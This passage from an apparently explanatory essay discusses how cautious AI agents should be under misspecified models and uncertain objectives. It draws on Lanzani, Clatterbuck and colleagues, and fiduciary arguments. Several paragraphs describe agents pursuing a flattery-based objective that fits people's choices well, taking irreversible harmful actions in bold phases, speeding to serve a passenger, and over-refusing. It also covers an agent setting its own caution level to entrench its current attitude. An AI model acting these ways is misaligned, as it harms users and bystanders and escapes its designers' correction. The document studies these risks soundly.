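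Lanzani gives an example in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The agent believes that heads comes up either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 40%, the closer model, and bets on tails forever, losing 0.2 a round on average. For Lanzani's agent, the average gap in fit approaches about 0.081, which makes the agent cautious enough to stay out if c is below 0.2. If the agent had also considered 60% possible, its concern would have faded and it would have bet on heads, gaining an average of 0.2 a round.

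Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c gives the agent two long-run guarantees. Its average payoff won't fall much below what it could have secured against any outcome, and it will be close to the best possible when one of its models is nearly right. On some problems, rules that react much more or much less strongly to a poor fit can't provide both guarantees. But the proof doesn't supply a c that works for every problem, and its conditions exclude cases where the best-fitting model depends on what the agent does.

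An agent that learns objectives could apply this to its model of people. If it assumes β = 3, it expects a person to pick the better of the two trajectories from the first section 95% of the time. A person whose β is 1 picks it 73% of the time. The gap therefore settles at about 0.27, and the agent stays concerned even though its posterior is nearly certain.

But a good fit doesn't prove that the objective is right. If people reliably choose the more flattering answer, a reward function for flattery will predict their choices very well, and the agent's concern will fade while it pursues the wrong objective. Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues' method for adjusting pessimism to each question, has a similar weakness because it uses only the reward model's scores.

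Lanzani's agent may also keep alternating between safe and bold actions. A safe action can produce results that its models explain well, which lowers its concern that they are wrong until it tries something bolder. The models then explain the results poorly, and the agent returns to the safe action. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy. An agent that could do irreversible damage might do it in a single bold phase.

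A designer who can't choose a level of aversion could look for a rule that performs well across many levels. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) finds that two simple classes of rule adapt nearly as well as far more flexible ones. This result covers only a problem with a single unknown number.

### When caution should fade

Whether an agent should become less cautious as data accumulate depends on why it is cautious, and its behaviour may not reveal why. QuantEcon shows that an agent with extreme risk aversion and an agent that doubts its model can make exactly the same choices. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found a risk-aversion coefficient γ of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, insurance or wages. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied that such numbers measure doubt about the model rather than dislike of risk. So Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can read λ as an index of how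 much an agent fears misspecification, and others can read it as a taste.

Caution should fade as estimates improve if its purpose is to correct estimation error, but not if it reflects an attitude to risk. Someone who prefers a certain $9 million to a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million has no reason to change their mind after a thousand flips confirm that the coin is fair.

Repetition can still change what such a person should do, because good and bad luck tend to offset each other. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that because automated agents make many more decisions than people do, they may give even cautious users reason to act more like expected-value maximizers. As with the hundred rounds of Bold, this doesn't apply to uncertainty about a fixed objective.

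Caution about unknown objectives is the hardest to set, because familiar situations provide little information about them. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* makes the general point that plentiful data often lack detail on what matters for a decision. Suppose an agent handles 300 familiar cases and no unlisted objective matters in any of them. Its designer can be 95% confident that such objectives matter in fewer than 1% of familiar cases, but has learned almost nothing about unfamiliar ones. Cohen and Hutter's threshold is hard to set for the same reason, since its right value depends on the prior probability of models in which something unprecedented goes wrong. The designer has to judge what the list of objectives may have left out and how much harm that could do.

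### Whose attitude to risk?

If an agent's caution expresses an attitude to risk, someone has to decide whose attitude it should express. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. The fashionable restaurant takes no bookings, and they have an even chance of getting a table. Nate would risk it, but Kate would book the dull one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't serve both well.

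The agent could copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think this suits an agent that represents someone, for instance by sending emails in their name. It also fits the view that people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. If a financial adviser secretly gambles with your savings and wins, you may still feel that you have lost something. Someone who cares only about the money has lost nothing, and may be better served by an agent that gets good results with a different attitude to risk.

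Clatterbuck and colleagues favour treating most agents as tools, with a menu of risk profiles that developers set and test. Investment firms already offer such menus. In one firm's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, whose largest loss was 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44%. To match users to agents, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. A user who answers 0 or 1 would get an agent that delivers them to the airport six hours before an international flight, while a user who answers 9 or 10 would arrive one hour before. The classes are crude, but they argue that general self-reports are more reliable than choices between imaginary lotteries.

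Developers also have a duty of care, which means taking precautions against harm they can foresee. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a developer reckless if they know about a risk and do too little about it, and negligent if they never check. They conclude that developers should test agents with different risk settings, publish the results, and perhaps refuse to offer some settings, such as one that would lead a financial assistant to put a client's savings into lottery tickets.

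Limits are easier to justify when other people bear the risk. If a passenger hates being late, a car that is cautious about lateness might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Its speeding would endanger everyone else on the road.

Developers choose how cautious a system will be even when no user sees the choice. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. According to accounts that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and used another that delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

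When a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts only one kind of harm. A client whose adviser is too timid can also fairly complain about losing a chance of gains, and assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already risk-averse.

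*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that when a developer revises an assistant mainly because it thinks the change is good for users, it owes them a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets them choose otherwise. Raising an agent's default caution could easily be such a change. The paper also argues that people with no commercial tie to the developer should review the developer's monitoring decisions.

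Mikaelson and colleagues propose profiles that would let users compare models by how cautious they are on average, how much their caution varies between subjects, and how sharply they switch from one option to the other. They point out that users want both caution that suits each context and behaviour they can predict from tests, but an agent that adapts its caution to the context is harder to predict than one that treats every gamble alike. They also worry that leading models are moving towards two extremes, either refusing too much or following expected value whatever the subject.

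Most of this debate concerns gambles whose odds the user could know. A user who accepts such gambles may not want an assistant to gamble on what the user meant. Nate accepts an even chance of missing a table, but he might be annoyed if an assistant booked Thai food when there was an even chance he meant something else. A developer would have to ask about the two kinds of risk separately.

### Could the agent choose for itself?

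An agent that sets its own k will usually favour its present attitude to risk, because it uses that attitude to make the choice. It might know more than its designer about how reliable its posterior is, but it learns nothing about how much caution is right by choosing k this way. In the running example, an agent with k = 0 that could set its future parameter would pick a value below 0.59, because any higher value loses expected reward. An agent starting from k = 1 would pick a value between 0.59 and 3.9, and one starting from k = 5 would pick a value above 3.9.

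Clatterbuck and colleagues notice the same problem for developers, who can be risk-averse or risk-seeking about which risk attitude to adopt. This leads to a regress, since someone could also ask how cautious to be about that choice.

The regress can end in a number. Suppose the agent's best estimate of the right k is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it adds a margin for possibly being too bold. If it applies the same k to this uncertainty, then

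k = 0.5 + 0.2k

so k = 0.625. That is enough to move the agent from Bold to Modest. If the standard deviation were 1 or more, the equation would have no positive solution, and each round of caution would call for another. Even when it has a solution, the designer chose the starting estimate, its spread and the decision to use the same attitude at every level.

Information from outside the agent is more useful. Lanzani's agent can raise or lower its caution because it can test its models against real observations, though someone still has to choose c. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell its user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions. The user would then be judging a risk the agent had taken, and the answer would give the agent a reason to change k that didn't come from k.
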